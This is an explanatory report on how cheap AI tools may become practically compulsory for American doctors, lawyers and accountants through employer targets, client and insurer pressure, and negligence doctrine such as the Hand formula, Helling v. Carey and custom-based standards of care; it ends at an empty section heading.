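# How cheap AI tools become hard for professionals to refuse

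## What is a de facto mandate to use AI?

Doctors, lawyers and accountants increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) tools that no law obliges them to use, but some have little practical freedom to decline. Imagine a physician at an American hospital in late 2026. The hospital has bought an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and its managers have set appointment lengths assuming that doctors will use it. Her colleagues use it and finish their notes before they go home. The company that supplies the hospital's record system has built the scribe into the screen she opens for each patient. She is still allowed to type her own notes, but if she does, she will run late and see fewer patients than scheduled, and she will earn less if the hospital pays by volume.

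Her position illustrates a de facto adoption mandate, in which no statute or licensing rule requires a tool, but practitioners who refuse it lose work, pay, insurance cover or a legal defence. To qualify as a mandate, the situation must also be one where most practitioners in the field cannot avoid these losses, for instance by changing employer or working alone.

US law does not seem to require professionals in medicine or law to use AI tools. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide by practising health lawyers, reports that the country has no federal statute dedicated to AI in medicine. The state laws it lists mostly require providers to disclose their use of AI or ban particular uses, such as AI that delivers therapy on its own. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on responsible AI in September 2025. The American Bar Association's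 Formal Opinion 512 sets conditions for lawyers who use AI. The D.C. Bar explains that they must reasonably understand the capabilities and limits of any AI tool they use, a requirement that does not apply to lawyers who use none.

Giving up any useful tool means losing its benefits, and that loss alone does not amount to a mandate. If our physician declines the scribe and spends an extra hour typing each evening, she has lost only the tool's benefit. She faces a de facto mandate when other people change their terms towards her, as when a manager shortens appointments or an insurer asks why she declined. Competition is a less clear case. A lawyer may lose clients to faster rivals even if nobody set out to punish her. The definition counts her case because she loses work, though "mandate" is a strong word for it.

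### Where the cost comes from

Several of these consequences arise from the law of negligence. A practitioner is negligent when they breach a duty of care and cause foreseeable harm to someone they owed that duty. They breach it by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of skill and care the law expects of them. *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (Physicians Practice, 2026) describes the standard for a doctor as usually what a reasonably competent provider in the same or a similar specialty would do in similar circumstances. Custom is what most practitioners in a field actually do. It can differ from the standard of care, but a doctor who departs from custom and harms a patient will have to explain why.

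This report also discusses two kinds of insurer. A liability insurer pays claims against a professional for negligent work. A health payer is an insurer or public programme that pays for patients' care. They may want different things from AI because liability insurers worry about lawsuits and health payers worry about medical bills.

Pressure on a practitioner can come from five directions:

- Price: a free tool removes expense as a reason to refuse. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions, costs licensed American clinicians nothing because drug and device companies pay for advertising on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).
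- Employers: they can order staff to use a particular tool, or set workloads that only its users can meet.
- Clients: most corporate departments want their outside firms to use AI on their matters, according to Thomson Reuters' *AI in Professional Services Report 2026* (2026), although firms also report conflicting instructions.
- Insurers: liability insurers now look at how organisations deploy and govern AI when they set terms, as Chambers notes, and that scrutiny could discourage use as well as encourage it.
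- Courts: a judge or jury might one day find it negligent to have left a cheap, widely available tool unused, a question that turns partly on the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

### How far adoption has gone

Discussions of AI use in medicine usually start with the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, and other writers have repeated the figure in that form.

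The 81% figure overstates how many physicians reported using AI. The AMA showed physicians a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which they "currently incorporate into your practice". Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one. The AMA reached 81% by adding the 9% who were unsure which of the tools their practice offered, and its full report labels the total "any awareness or use". The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so the fairer comparison is 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, which is still nearly double in three years. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Physicians also used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%) and to assist diagnosis (17%).

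Doximity, an online network for doctors that also offers AI tools, asked its members: "Are you currently using AI in your practice?" The share who said yes rose from 47% in March and April 2025 to 63% between November 2025 and January 2026. The two rounds together covered 3,151 physicians in 15 specialties, and the company warns that they may not represent doctors in general. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on 12 November that more than half of physicians in Doximity's newest survey were using AI every day. But only 28% of doctors said their workplace had clear policies on AI, and three in four had caught errors in its output, according to *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yesil, 2026).

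Estimates of how many lawyers use AI vary by survey. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports 62%, up from 30% two years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports 83% of just over 700 lawyers. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am in September and October 2025, in which nearly seven in ten said they used generative AI, the kind that writes text, for work. Use looks universal among the largest firms. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology said they had used legal AI tools in 2025. However, firms chose which questions to answer,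 and a firm could answer yes even if only one of its lawyers used the tools.

The spread is even wider in accounting. CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice* (2026) reports a finding by Karbon, a software company, that 98% of accounting professionals use AI. Yet only 34% of tax firms were deploying generative AI across the organisation in 2026, up from 21% a year before, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). These figures can both be right, because an accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy an email counts towards the 98% even if her firm has bought nothing. The samples also lean towards tax and bookkeeping. For example, Accounting Today reports a survey of 1,000 American accountants in March 2026 that included only people who do tax research, and found that their use of AI for it had doubled. It is hard to tell from figures like these how many auditors,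 who check other organisations' accounts, use AI.

### What the surveys leave open

Many of the organisations that count AI users also sell to them. The law-firm surveys compared in the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) all came from legal technology companies: Clio, Thomson Reuters and 8am. Their figures may still be accurate, and the Texas bar, which sells no software, also found a steep rise. But people who like a technology are probably more willing to answer a survey about it. Question design can also make the tools look better. When Financial Cents, another software company, surveyed 486 accountants and bookkeepers in the summer of 2026, it asked about time saved and return on investment only if the respondent's firm used AI.

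"Use" can also mean as little as one query a month, and the AMA asked how often physicians used AI for personal purposes at home, but not how often they used it at work. Other surveys fill part of that gap. Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software, found that 52% of doctors used generative AI daily, 22% weekly, 10% monthly and 9% never. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm lawyers used AI at least once a week in 2026, and that the share using it three or more times a week had risen from 27% to 47% in a year. *Accounting trends 2026* (2026), from the bookkeeping company Zeni, reports daily use by 54% of the accountants it covers. Occasional use therefore cannot account for most of the reported adoption, at least among people who answer surveys.

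How often people use a tool does not show why they use it. A doctor who opens an AI scribe forty times a day may love it or may have no other way to keep to her schedule, and she would give the same answer on a usage survey either way.

### The rival explanation

People may adopt these tools because the tools help them, and there is good evidence for this explanation. In Doximity's survey, three quarters of AI users said AI had already cut their administrative burden and improved their job satisfaction, and only 5% of all respondents had no interest in using it. The reported benefits are users' impressions, not trial results, but people decide whether to adopt a tool based on their impressions.

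Employers seem unlikely to have driven most of the growth in use of at least one AI product. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, of how 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians sent 270 million queries over that period. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, contrasted this with electronic health records, which he said spread slowly and only after government regulation. Clinicians can sign up for OpenEvidence on their own with their federally issued identification number, and no hospital has to buy it. These findings don't settle whether employers drive the use of AI scribes that hospitals buy and build into their record systems.

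In law, too, employees seem to be ahead of their employers in using AI. LawNext reports that 8am found firms well behind individual practitioners, and that most firms had no formal AI policy or training. If orders from above were the main cause, one would expect firms to be ahead.

There are still signs of pressure to use AI. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports an August 2026 Doximity survey in which a fifth of physicians said they already faced higher expectations of productivity because of AI, and 42% worried that they would in future. Bloomberg Law found that law firms were adopting AI mainly because of competition. Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Industry Forecasts Bright Future With AI Adoption* (2026) reports that an executive of the Association of International Certified Professional Accountants said accountants must adopt AI or risk irrelevance,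 though a trade body's warning does not itself put anyone out of work. The physicians' figures show a real burden for some, but a fifth is well short of most. On this measure, American medicine had not met one of the three tests, a burden that most practitioners cannot avoid.

The two explanations can also both hold, one after the other. Suppose seven in ten doctors adopt an AI scribe because they like it. Their manager notices that they finish on time and shortens everyone's appointments. The other three now have less time to see each patient and write their own notes, because of choices their colleagues made freely. High voluntary adoption is therefore weak evidence against a mandate, and may lead to one.

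The clearest evidence of whether professionals use an AI tool because of pressure or preference would come from changing the pressure while keeping the tool the same. If a hospital group gave every clinic the same AI scribe but raised patient targets in only half of them, and use rose sharply only in those clinics, the targets would be the likely cause. If a firm dropped its instruction to use AI and use held steady, preference would be the better explanation.

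Comparing employed physicians with those in private practice is easier but less conclusive. In *Ready for health AI?*, Robeznieks (2025) reported that 72% of employed physicians used AI, against 64% of those in private practice. Employers may be pushing physicians to use AI, or they may be paying for tools that small practices cannot afford. Robeznieks also raises cost as an issue. The eight-point gap is also small if employers are the main reason physicians use AI.

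The most direct evidence of a de facto mandate would come from comparing professionals who refuse AI with similar colleagues who accept it, to see whether the refusers lose pay, patients, clients or insurance cover. The comparison would have to account for differences such as age, because younger doctors use AI more and age affects earnings for reasons unrelated to software. *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026* (Becker's ASC Review, 2026) reports that 73% of physicians in their thirties used AI daily or weekly, against 66% of all those surveyed. Still, refusers are not rare. More than a third of the lawyers in the State Bar of Texas survey did not use AI, and ethical concerns were the reason they gave most often, at 59%. An inexpensive first step would be to ask those lawyers what they had lost by not using it.

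## When does a cheap tool become a legal duty?

A practitioner who refuses a tool can lose a legal defence if a court decides that a careful person would have used the tool. American judges have reasoned this way about cheap devices for almost a century, including in two well-known rulings on a ship's radio and an eye test.

### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At about midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, but the weather was fair and they went on. By noon the next day a gale was blowing, and each tug lost a barge. The owners of the coal sued the barges, and the barges' owner sued the tugs.

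In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, liable for lacking proper radios. He also blamed the barges, whose pumps had failed. A working radio would have given the tugs' masters reason to stop. The morning forecast from Arlington had predicted increasing winds, and four other tows took shelter at the Breakwater that afternoon. The evening forecast was worse, but the Montrose and the Hooper missed it because the only receivers on board belonged to the crew and did not work.

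*The T.J. Hooper*, Whitney's handout for an economics course, reprints Hand's reasoning on this point. A suitable receiver cost little and was "reasonably reliable if kept up". Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with receivers, so the defendants had done as much as most of their trade. But Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

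Those lines are the famous part of the opinion, but Hand did not need them to decide the case. He found that the trade had no custom about radios, since some tugs carried them and others did not. When some owners had thought a device necessary, he wrote, the court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack. On that reasoning, a plaintiff does not have to show that nearly everyone uses a tool, only that a few early adopters were right to think it necessary.

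### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about another sunken barge, Hand offered a way to judge whether a precaution is worth taking. In January 1944 the barge Anna C was lying at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour when the crew of the tug Carroll adjusted the barge's mooring lines. The lines gave way, and the barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board the barge to notice the leak. Its attendant had left 21 hours earlier and later invented a story to explain his absence.

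Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and said custom might settle that.

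Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so a precaution's cost should be compared with only the part of the expected harm that it would prevent. The legal scholar Mark Grady, in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (1994), reads the Anna C case this way: an attendant was worth hiring if he cost less than the expected harm he would prevent. But courts do not apply this test mechanically. In *The American Negligence Rule* (2019), Grady points out that American juries may forgive defendants who left out a precaution well worth its cost. One jury excused a grocery shop that had not laid anti-slip runners, although the shop's own safety standards required them.

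### A cheap test for a rare disease

Barbara Helling first saw her ophthalmologists in 1959 for short-sightedness. From 1963 she went back repeatedly with problems they attributed to her contact lenses. They did not measure the pressure in her eyes until October 1968. By then she was 32, and glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure usually damages the optic nerve, had destroyed most of her sight. One of the doctors estimated that she had had glaucoma for ten years or more.

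In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The disease affected 2% to 3% of people over 40 but only about one in 25,000 younger people. The jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court of Washington state reversed. Justice Hunter's opinion quoted Hand's point that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices. It held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving a new jury to decide only the damages. Hunter wrote that the test was simple, harmless and "relatively inexpensive", and that giving it required no judgment.

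The ruling in Helling's case went further than *The T. J. Hooper*. Some tug owners had already bought radios, whereas no expert in the case said that ophthalmologists should routinely test younger patients. The ruling also departed from courts' usual deference to professional custom. Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling the doctors careless. He thought the court was really imposing strict liability, or liability without fault, because Helling should not have to bear a loss that a simple test would have prevented.

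The court never worked out what the test would cost if doctors gave it to everyone. Peizer, in *Physicians and Surgeons* (1975), reported that Seattle optometrists charged $5 to $10 for it. At one case in 25,000 patients, finding one case would cost $125,000 to $250,000. That might still be a reasonable price for saving a young woman's sight, but doctors would have to repeat the test over the years, because a patient with normal pressure at 25 can develop glaucoma at 30.

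The pressure test also produces false alarms. An ophthalmologist Peizer consulted told him that some people with high pressure do not have glaucoma and some with low pressure do, so a high reading calls for more tests. If, for illustration, one healthy patient in 100 had a high reading, doctors would have to follow up about 250 healthy people for every real case. The instrument could also scratch the cornea. Utter mentioned that abnormal readings required further tests, but neither he nor Hunter counted the cost of those tests.

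Peizer also worried about how far the principle would extend. Doctors have many other quick, safe and cheap tests, and he estimated that a set of common ones would cost $150 to $300 per patient. Each test might look like a bargain to a court that considered it alone, in a lawsuit brought by the one patient it would have helped.

Still, Peizer thought the ruling could be defended. The doctors' main reason for not testing younger patients was that the disease was rare, and judges and jurors can weigh a probability without medical training. He was willing to let them do so "where accurate statistical assessments of risk are available".

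### What became of the ruling

Washington's legislature tried to reverse *Helling* in 1975 with a law requiring patients who sued to prove that the practitioner had lacked the skill, care and learning of others in the same profession. The state's Supreme Court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that reasonable prudence could still require more than the profession's usual practice. The patient, Elisabeth Gates, was 54 and very short-sighted, which doubled her risk of glaucoma. Her ophthalmologist had given her the cheap eye-pressure test and was sued anyway.

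Pressure tests on patients under 40 later became more common at optometry centres in Pennsylvania and Maryland, according to *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists* (1983), which cites literature suggesting that the increase was national. *Helling* may have contributed, although it bound no court outside Washington. New equipment may also have contributed. Peizer had already found eye specialists buying machines, at more than $2,000 each, to replace hand instruments that scratched the cornea.

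The medical case for testing everyone for glaucoma remains unproven. Glaucoma Today's *Is glaucoma screening worthwhile* reports that the economic models published by then all showed too little evidence to support widespread screening in developed countries. Screening people at high risk looked more promising, but one project for elderly African Americans failed because few participants came back for follow-up. KevinMD's *Open angle glaucoma to screen or not to screen* (2022) reports that the US Preventive Services Task Force found insufficient evidence in May 2022 for screening adults in general, but argues that Black and Hispanic patients should still be screened.

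The court was more certain of the test's value in 1974 than the Task Force was 48 years later. This does not prove that Helling's doctors were right, because insufficient evidence does not mean that a test is useless, and Helling was a patient with years of eye complaints rather than a randomly chosen member of the public.

### Counting the full cost of an AI tool

The same calculation can apply to an AI tool. As an illustration, suppose a professional makes a serious error in 2 of every 1,000 cases, and each error costs $200,000. The expected loss is $400 a case. A tool that prevents half of these errors is worth $200 a case, and one that prevents 5% is worth $20.

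Suppose too that the licence costs $5 a case. Verifying the output takes the professional ten minutes, which costs $25 at $150 an hour, and following up false alarms costs another $15. The checking cost is therefore $40, and the full cost is $45.

| Share of errors prevented | Value per case | Value minus licence ($5) | Value minus full cost ($45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | $195 | $155 |
| 5% | $20 | $15 | −$25 |

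The strong tool is worth using whether a court considers only the licence or the full cost. The weak tool looks like a required precaution if the court considers only the licence, since $5 is less than $20. At the full cost it is a waste of money, and a professional is sensible to refuse it.

The break-even point depends mostly on the cost of checking. If the licence were the only cost, a tool would have to prevent 1.25% of errors to pay for itself. With checking included, it would have to prevent 11.25%, and even a free tool would have to prevent 10%.

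Many real tools are already cheap or free. OpenEvidence was free to American clinicians in 2026, when the alternatives were an hour in the medical literature or a call to a specialist colleague. OpenAI's first paid version of ChatGPT, launched in February 2023, cost $20 a month, less than many American lawyers charge for ten minutes' work. Refusing a tool looks stubborn when it costs so little compared with a professional's time, but professionals still have to spend some of that time checking the answers.

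They could save money by not checking, but then the tool's mistakes would get through. If an unchecked tool introduced a new $200,000 error in one case in 10,000, the added loss would average $20 a case, which would cancel the weak tool's entire benefit. Costs also add up across tools, as Peizer feared with medical tests. Ten tools like the one in the example would add $400 in checking costs to every case, as much as the entire expected loss.

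The share of errors prevented is the hardest figure in the example to find. Buyers know the licence fee, and an office can time its own staff as they check. But to measure the share of errors prevented, someone has to compare results with and without the tool in the setting where people use it. An unverified tool has no independent evidence of this kind. A high test score is a poor substitute, because the professional might have caught the same errors unaided or might ignore the tool's correct warnings. Without this figure, nobody can tell whether the tool in the example belongs in the top or bottom row of the table.

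This gap could easily go unnoticed in a lawsuit. Years later, the plaintiff's expert could run the tool on the old file for almost nothing and show the jury that it flags the mistake. That would be good evidence that the tool could have helped this plaintiff, but not of how many errors it misses or how many false alarms it raises in other people's files. Hunter had the same difficulty in *Helling*, where only the one patient in 25,000 was in court. Whether American courts would now treat a failure to use AI as negligent is a separate question.

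### Buying once and checking every time

Checking is so burdensome because people must keep doing it. Grady's 2019 article distinguishes between durable precautions, such as fire escapes, which people buy once and which keep working, and nondurable precautions, such as looking over your shoulder before changing lanes, which people must repeat. Most durable precautions need some repeated work too, since someone has to inspect the fire escape. Similarly, the tugs in *The T. J. Hooper* had radio receivers on board, but nobody had kept them in working order.

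An AI licence is close to a durable precaution, because a firm only has to buy it once a year. Verifying the output is nondurable, because a doctor who finds no mistakes in one patient's note still has to read the next patient's. If she sees 20 patients a day for 220 days a year, she has 4,400 notes to check, and checking 99% of them still leaves 44 unread.

Courts can be harsh about such lapses, which Grady's 1994 article calls compliance errors. In one case he describes, a roller coaster employee had to brake each car before it reached a curve. He missed one, the car left the track, and the court held that the miss was negligent in itself. Nobody can brake on time every time, and the effort of trying may outweigh the harm it prevents. But courts can rarely tell a reasonable person's occasional slip from a careless person's frequent one, so, Grady argues, they usually penalise both.

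In *Technology & Torts* (2010), De Mot and Depoorter imagine a nurse who must check a machine 500 times at $100 a check. Each missed check carries a 2% chance of harm, which they value at $100,000. With $5,000 of training the nurse remembers 99% of the checks, and with $25,000 he remembers them all. The total expected cost is $64,500 with the cheaper training and $75,000 with the more expensive training. The cheaper training is therefore the sensible choice, but the nurse will miss about five checks and be liable if any of them leads to harm. De Mot and Depoorter add that fear of lawsuits can make matters worse, because a doctor who keeps returning to one machine may forget another.

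Courts sometimes treat professionals more leniently than they treated the roller coaster's owner. A Colorado lawyer missed the deadline for filing a client's claim because he forgot, and he admitted that he had "screwed up", but the jury cleared him. In 1994 Grady wrote, citing an Alabama case, that a surgeon who forgot to count her sponges could not plead an innocent mistake to a jury. By 2019 he reported that Alabama's highest court had changed course and that juries could forgive surgeons for leaving things inside patients. A jury might also forgive a professional who misses an AI tool's mistake, but the professional could not count on it.

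Safety equipment can also create new ways to be negligent. Grady compares an airliner that vanished between Alaska and Seattle with a crab boat that sank in good weather. The court in the airliner case allowed negligence to be inferred from the disappearance alone, but the court in the boat case did not. Grady attributes the difference to the airliner having far more instruments to inspect and monitor, which makes a human lapse a more likely cause of its loss. Similarly, a doctor who buys an AI tool that issues warnings can now overlook a warning she would never have received without it.

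One objection to this theory is that remembering may take very little effort. Heald's *Mindlessness and Nondurable Precautions* (1993) draws on psychological research suggesting that people mostly remember automatically, in response to familiar cues. If so, courts lose little by ignoring the effort. That seems right for a driver who glances at a mirror, but it fits AI output less well. A doctor can make a habit of opening every draft note, but a false sentence in it may read just like the true ones around it, so she may have no cue to check it. Surveys that count the doctors who have caught errors in AI output can't measure how often errors get through, because doctors can't report the ones they missed.

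## How can a profession's own habits raise its standard of care?

American courts have usually let doctors set their own standard of care, which Hand refused to let a trade do in *The T. J. Hooper*. In a medical malpractice case, a negligence claim against a health provider, courts have traditionally asked only whether the defendant followed professional custom. So if enough doctors start using a new tool, the standard of care can rise even though no judge or legislator has decided that the tool is worth using.

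### Why courts defer to doctors

The legal scholar Philip Peters dated the custom rule to the late nineteenth century in *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (2002). In a later article, *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, he placed its origin after the start of the twentieth century and linked it to doctors' rising social status.

Judges have defended the rule on two grounds. One is that jurors know too little medicine. A Missouri court wrote in 1937 that juries should not be free to call a treatment negligent when the most skilful surgeons uniformly used it. The other is that doctors put their patients first, which Arizona's Supreme Court gave as the reason for letting doctors, but not car engineers, set their own standard.

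Peters finds both grounds weak. Patients win only about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers think they should win, so any bias juries have seems to favour doctors. Doctors also respond to money, since those who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order more of its tests than other doctors do. And medical custom can lag far behind research. Fifteen years after a major study showed that tight control of blood sugar reduced the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year.

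The custom rule also leaves little room to ask whether a practice works. Peters quotes a 2017 Wisconsin case in which the court reasoned that the standard of care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, cites a federal appeals court that let a trial judge exclude evidence of a treatment's effectiveness because the only issue was whether the doctor had departed from accepted practice. Under a rule this strict, doctors could be legally expected to use an unverified tool just because most of their colleagues did.

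Peters notes that the leading summary of the law on lawyers describes normal professional practice as the usual measure of care for all professions.

### From local custom to competent care

Courts first judged doctors by local custom, so a doctor was careful enough if she did what other doctors nearby did, even if doctors elsewhere did better. States later began to replace this rule with a national standard, as the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld describes in a 2015 review for Jotwell, an online law journal. The change was uneven. Among the statutes that Peters listed in 2002, Oregon's compared a doctor with careful doctors in the same or a similar community, and Virginia's compared a doctor with prudent practitioners in the state.

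Some courts also began to ask what doctors should do, rather than what they usually did. Wyoming's Supreme Court reasoned that a negligent practice is still negligent when other people follow it too. By 2002, Peters counted eleven states, plus the District of Columbia, that had expressly refused to treat custom as conclusive. Washington, where *Helling* was decided, was one of them. Courts in another nine states asked what a reasonable physician would have done, without saying what role custom should play.

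The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, moved in the same direction with its restatement of malpractice law. Restatements summarise American law and recommend improvements. They do not bind courts, but judges often cite them. The institute's members approved this one in May 2024 (*Torts*, 2024).

Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) reproduces the new definition of reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. Some teachers call this a "reasonable physician" standard, as in UNLV's casebook supplement *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. But Peters, who advised the drafters, notes that they avoided that phrase. He suspects they wanted jurors to rely on what other physicians consider competent rather than on their own views.

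Suppose 80% of radiologists run an AI check on every scan. Under a custom rule, a radiologist who reads scans unaided has departed from usual practice. Under the restatement, she meets the standard if her peers would still call unaided reading competent. They might well do so if they had worked that way themselves five years earlier, but they might not after another ten years with the tool.

The drafters struggled over how much custom should count. An early draft treated it as presumptively setting the standard, and Peters reports that the plaintiffs' side objected fiercely. In January 2024 the institute's council settled on softer wording, which says that prevailing practice is usually competent but does not decide the case. The drafters still did not go as far as *Helling*, which they called "anomalous".

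The restatement also lets doctors defend themselves by showing that they followed an authoritative practice guideline, but patients cannot use a guideline to prove a breach. A guideline that recommended an AI tool would therefore help doctors who used it without proving a breach by those who refused. Under the restatement, courts should also consider the resources available in the doctor's practice setting. A small clinic could argue that it had no access to an expensive system, but that argument would be hard to make if the system were free.

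Scholars disagree about how much custom still matters. Peters argues that nearly half the states have abandoned the custom rule and that many others ignore it in practice, partly because expert witnesses rarely know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. Satz and Vertinsky (2025), in *Customary Corruption*, hand-coded statutes and court decisions and found that custom still played a critical role in most states. The disagreement is partly about how to read unclear law. In 2002 Peters listed Wisconsin among the states that had abandoned the custom rule, but he later used the 2017 Wisconsin case as an example of the rule.

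The restatement has not settled the matter. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, advises physicians that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. The US Supreme Court cited the restatement in March 2026, but in a case about free speech (Jennifer Hunter, *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d*, 2026).

### The English tests

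English courts defer to professional opinion without requiring that most of the profession share it. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The doctor had not restrained him, but many doctors believed restraints could make fractures more likely. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The jury cleared the doctor, as MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* recounts. Courts now apply the test to professionals in all fields, according to isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*.

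*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added a limit. The House of Lords had to consider whether it would have been negligent not to put a tube into the airway of a boy with breathing problems. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said a doctor could not escape liability merely by finding experts who agreed with her. He said a judge may reject their opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis, but he expected this to be rare, as a case summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University explains. The UK Supreme Court was still using both tests in 2023, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to Treat* (2023).

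These tests protect a professional who refuses an AI tool more than a strict custom rule would. She can be in the minority, as long as a responsible body of colleagues also works without the tool and has logical reasons to. Some American states have a similar defence for practices that a "respectable minority" of physicians follow. Gibson thinks this defence usually amounts to little more than an extra instruction to the jury.

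### How extra caution becomes the rule

Gibson gave the name "doctrinal feedback" to the process by which extra caution becomes custom and so raises the legal standard. He imagines a physician examining a swollen lymph node. After a physical examination and X-rays, she is nearly certain that the patient has an infection and needs only antibiotics. The process then runs as follows:

1. The standard of care is vague. The physician cannot be sure what a jury would call reasonable, and there is a small chance that the swelling is cancer.
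2. Extra caution costs her little, so she orders an ultrasound that she believes is unnecessary.
3. Other physicians do the same, and the ultrasound becomes common practice.
4. Courts look to common practice to decide what reasonable care is. A physician who leaves out the ultrasound now risks falling below the standard.

A physician who wants a margin of safety must now do more, such as order a biopsy, and the process can start again.

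The reasoning behind the second step comes from John Calfee and Richard Craswell, who studied how people respond to uncertain legal rules. A rational person will do less than a vague rule requires if she would gain a lot by cutting corners and would probably get away with it. She will do more than it requires if she could face large costs even after obeying it and extra caution costs comparatively little.

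For example, suppose a physician takes reasonable care but still faces a one-in-1,000 chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $50,000 in lost time and reputation. Her expected loss is $50. If an ultrasound halves that chance, it saves her $25 on average. She will order it if it takes $5 worth of her time, even if it costs the patient's health payer $200 and almost never changes the treatment.

Gibson argues that this incentive remains even when liability insurance covers the claim, because doctors still suffer distress, lost time and damage to their reputation from a lawsuit, including one they win. Doctors also overestimate their chances of being sued, by a factor of three in one study he cites.

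The third step can happen even when physicians have different motives. Some may fear lawsuits, others may earn a fee from the test, and others may assume that their colleagues know something they don't. Each new user makes the practice look more respectable to the next, especially if the early users are prominent.

Gibson accepts that feedback cannot be the whole of negligence law, or everyone would be taking extreme precautions. The feedback is stronger when the law follows behaviour more closely. A fixed speed limit stays the same however people drive. But if officials reset the limit each day to match the average speed, and nervous drivers always stayed a little below it, the limit would keep falling. Malpractice law under a strict custom rule works like the adjustable limit. The restatement should weaken the effect, because it lets jurors look beyond what doctors usually do.

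Richard Epstein has more faith in custom. He argues that customs tend to be efficient when they arise from repeated voluntary dealings, and that courts know less than the people involved and have weaker reasons to get the answer right. Gibson replies that people turn to custom when the law is vague, which is when they are most likely to be overcautious. His reply is especially strong in medicine, because an insured patient has little reason to object to a wasteful test and the doctor may earn a fee for it.

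There is better evidence that physicians practise defensively than that this extra care went on to raise the legal standard. In a survey of six specialties that Gibson cites, more than nine in ten physicians said they sometimes or often provided care mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Respondents to such surveys may exaggerate, but studies using other methods also found the behaviour. Gibson relies mainly on the history of fetal monitors as evidence that such care raised the legal standard.

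Gibson's account only partly fits AI tools. A physician may earn a fee for an ultrasound but nothing for the time she spends checking AI output. She may also adopt an AI scribe to get home earlier rather than to avoid lawsuits. Gibson allows for that possibility, because if courts follow practice, a change in practice can raise the standard whatever caused it.

### How sellers can shape custom

If custom sets the legal standard, a company that changes what doctors do can also change what courts expect of them. Satz and Vertinsky argue that drug companies have done this by influencing doctors' education, scientific studies and government regulation to sell more drugs. The resulting prescribing habits then help determine whether a doctor has met the standard of care. They rely on illustrative case studies, which can show that this happens but not how often. Satz and Vertinsky want courts to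 stop treating custom as decisive when judging prescribing.

Gibson illustrates the industry's reach by reporting that commercial sources, including drug and device companies, supplied 61% of the revenue of American continuing medical education programmes in 2006. He also describes how cardiologists adopted drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, without evidence that they were better than bare metal ones. The manufacturer Cordis introduced its coated stent in June 2003, and by 2006 more than 90% of the stents cardiologists placed were coated. Later trials found that coated stents carried a higher risk of clots unless patients took drugs to prevent them.

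AI companies could shape custom in the same way. A company that offers professionals a free tool only has to persuade enough of them to use it, not convince a court that careful people do. The professionals may have good reasons to use it.

### A model of adoption under pressure

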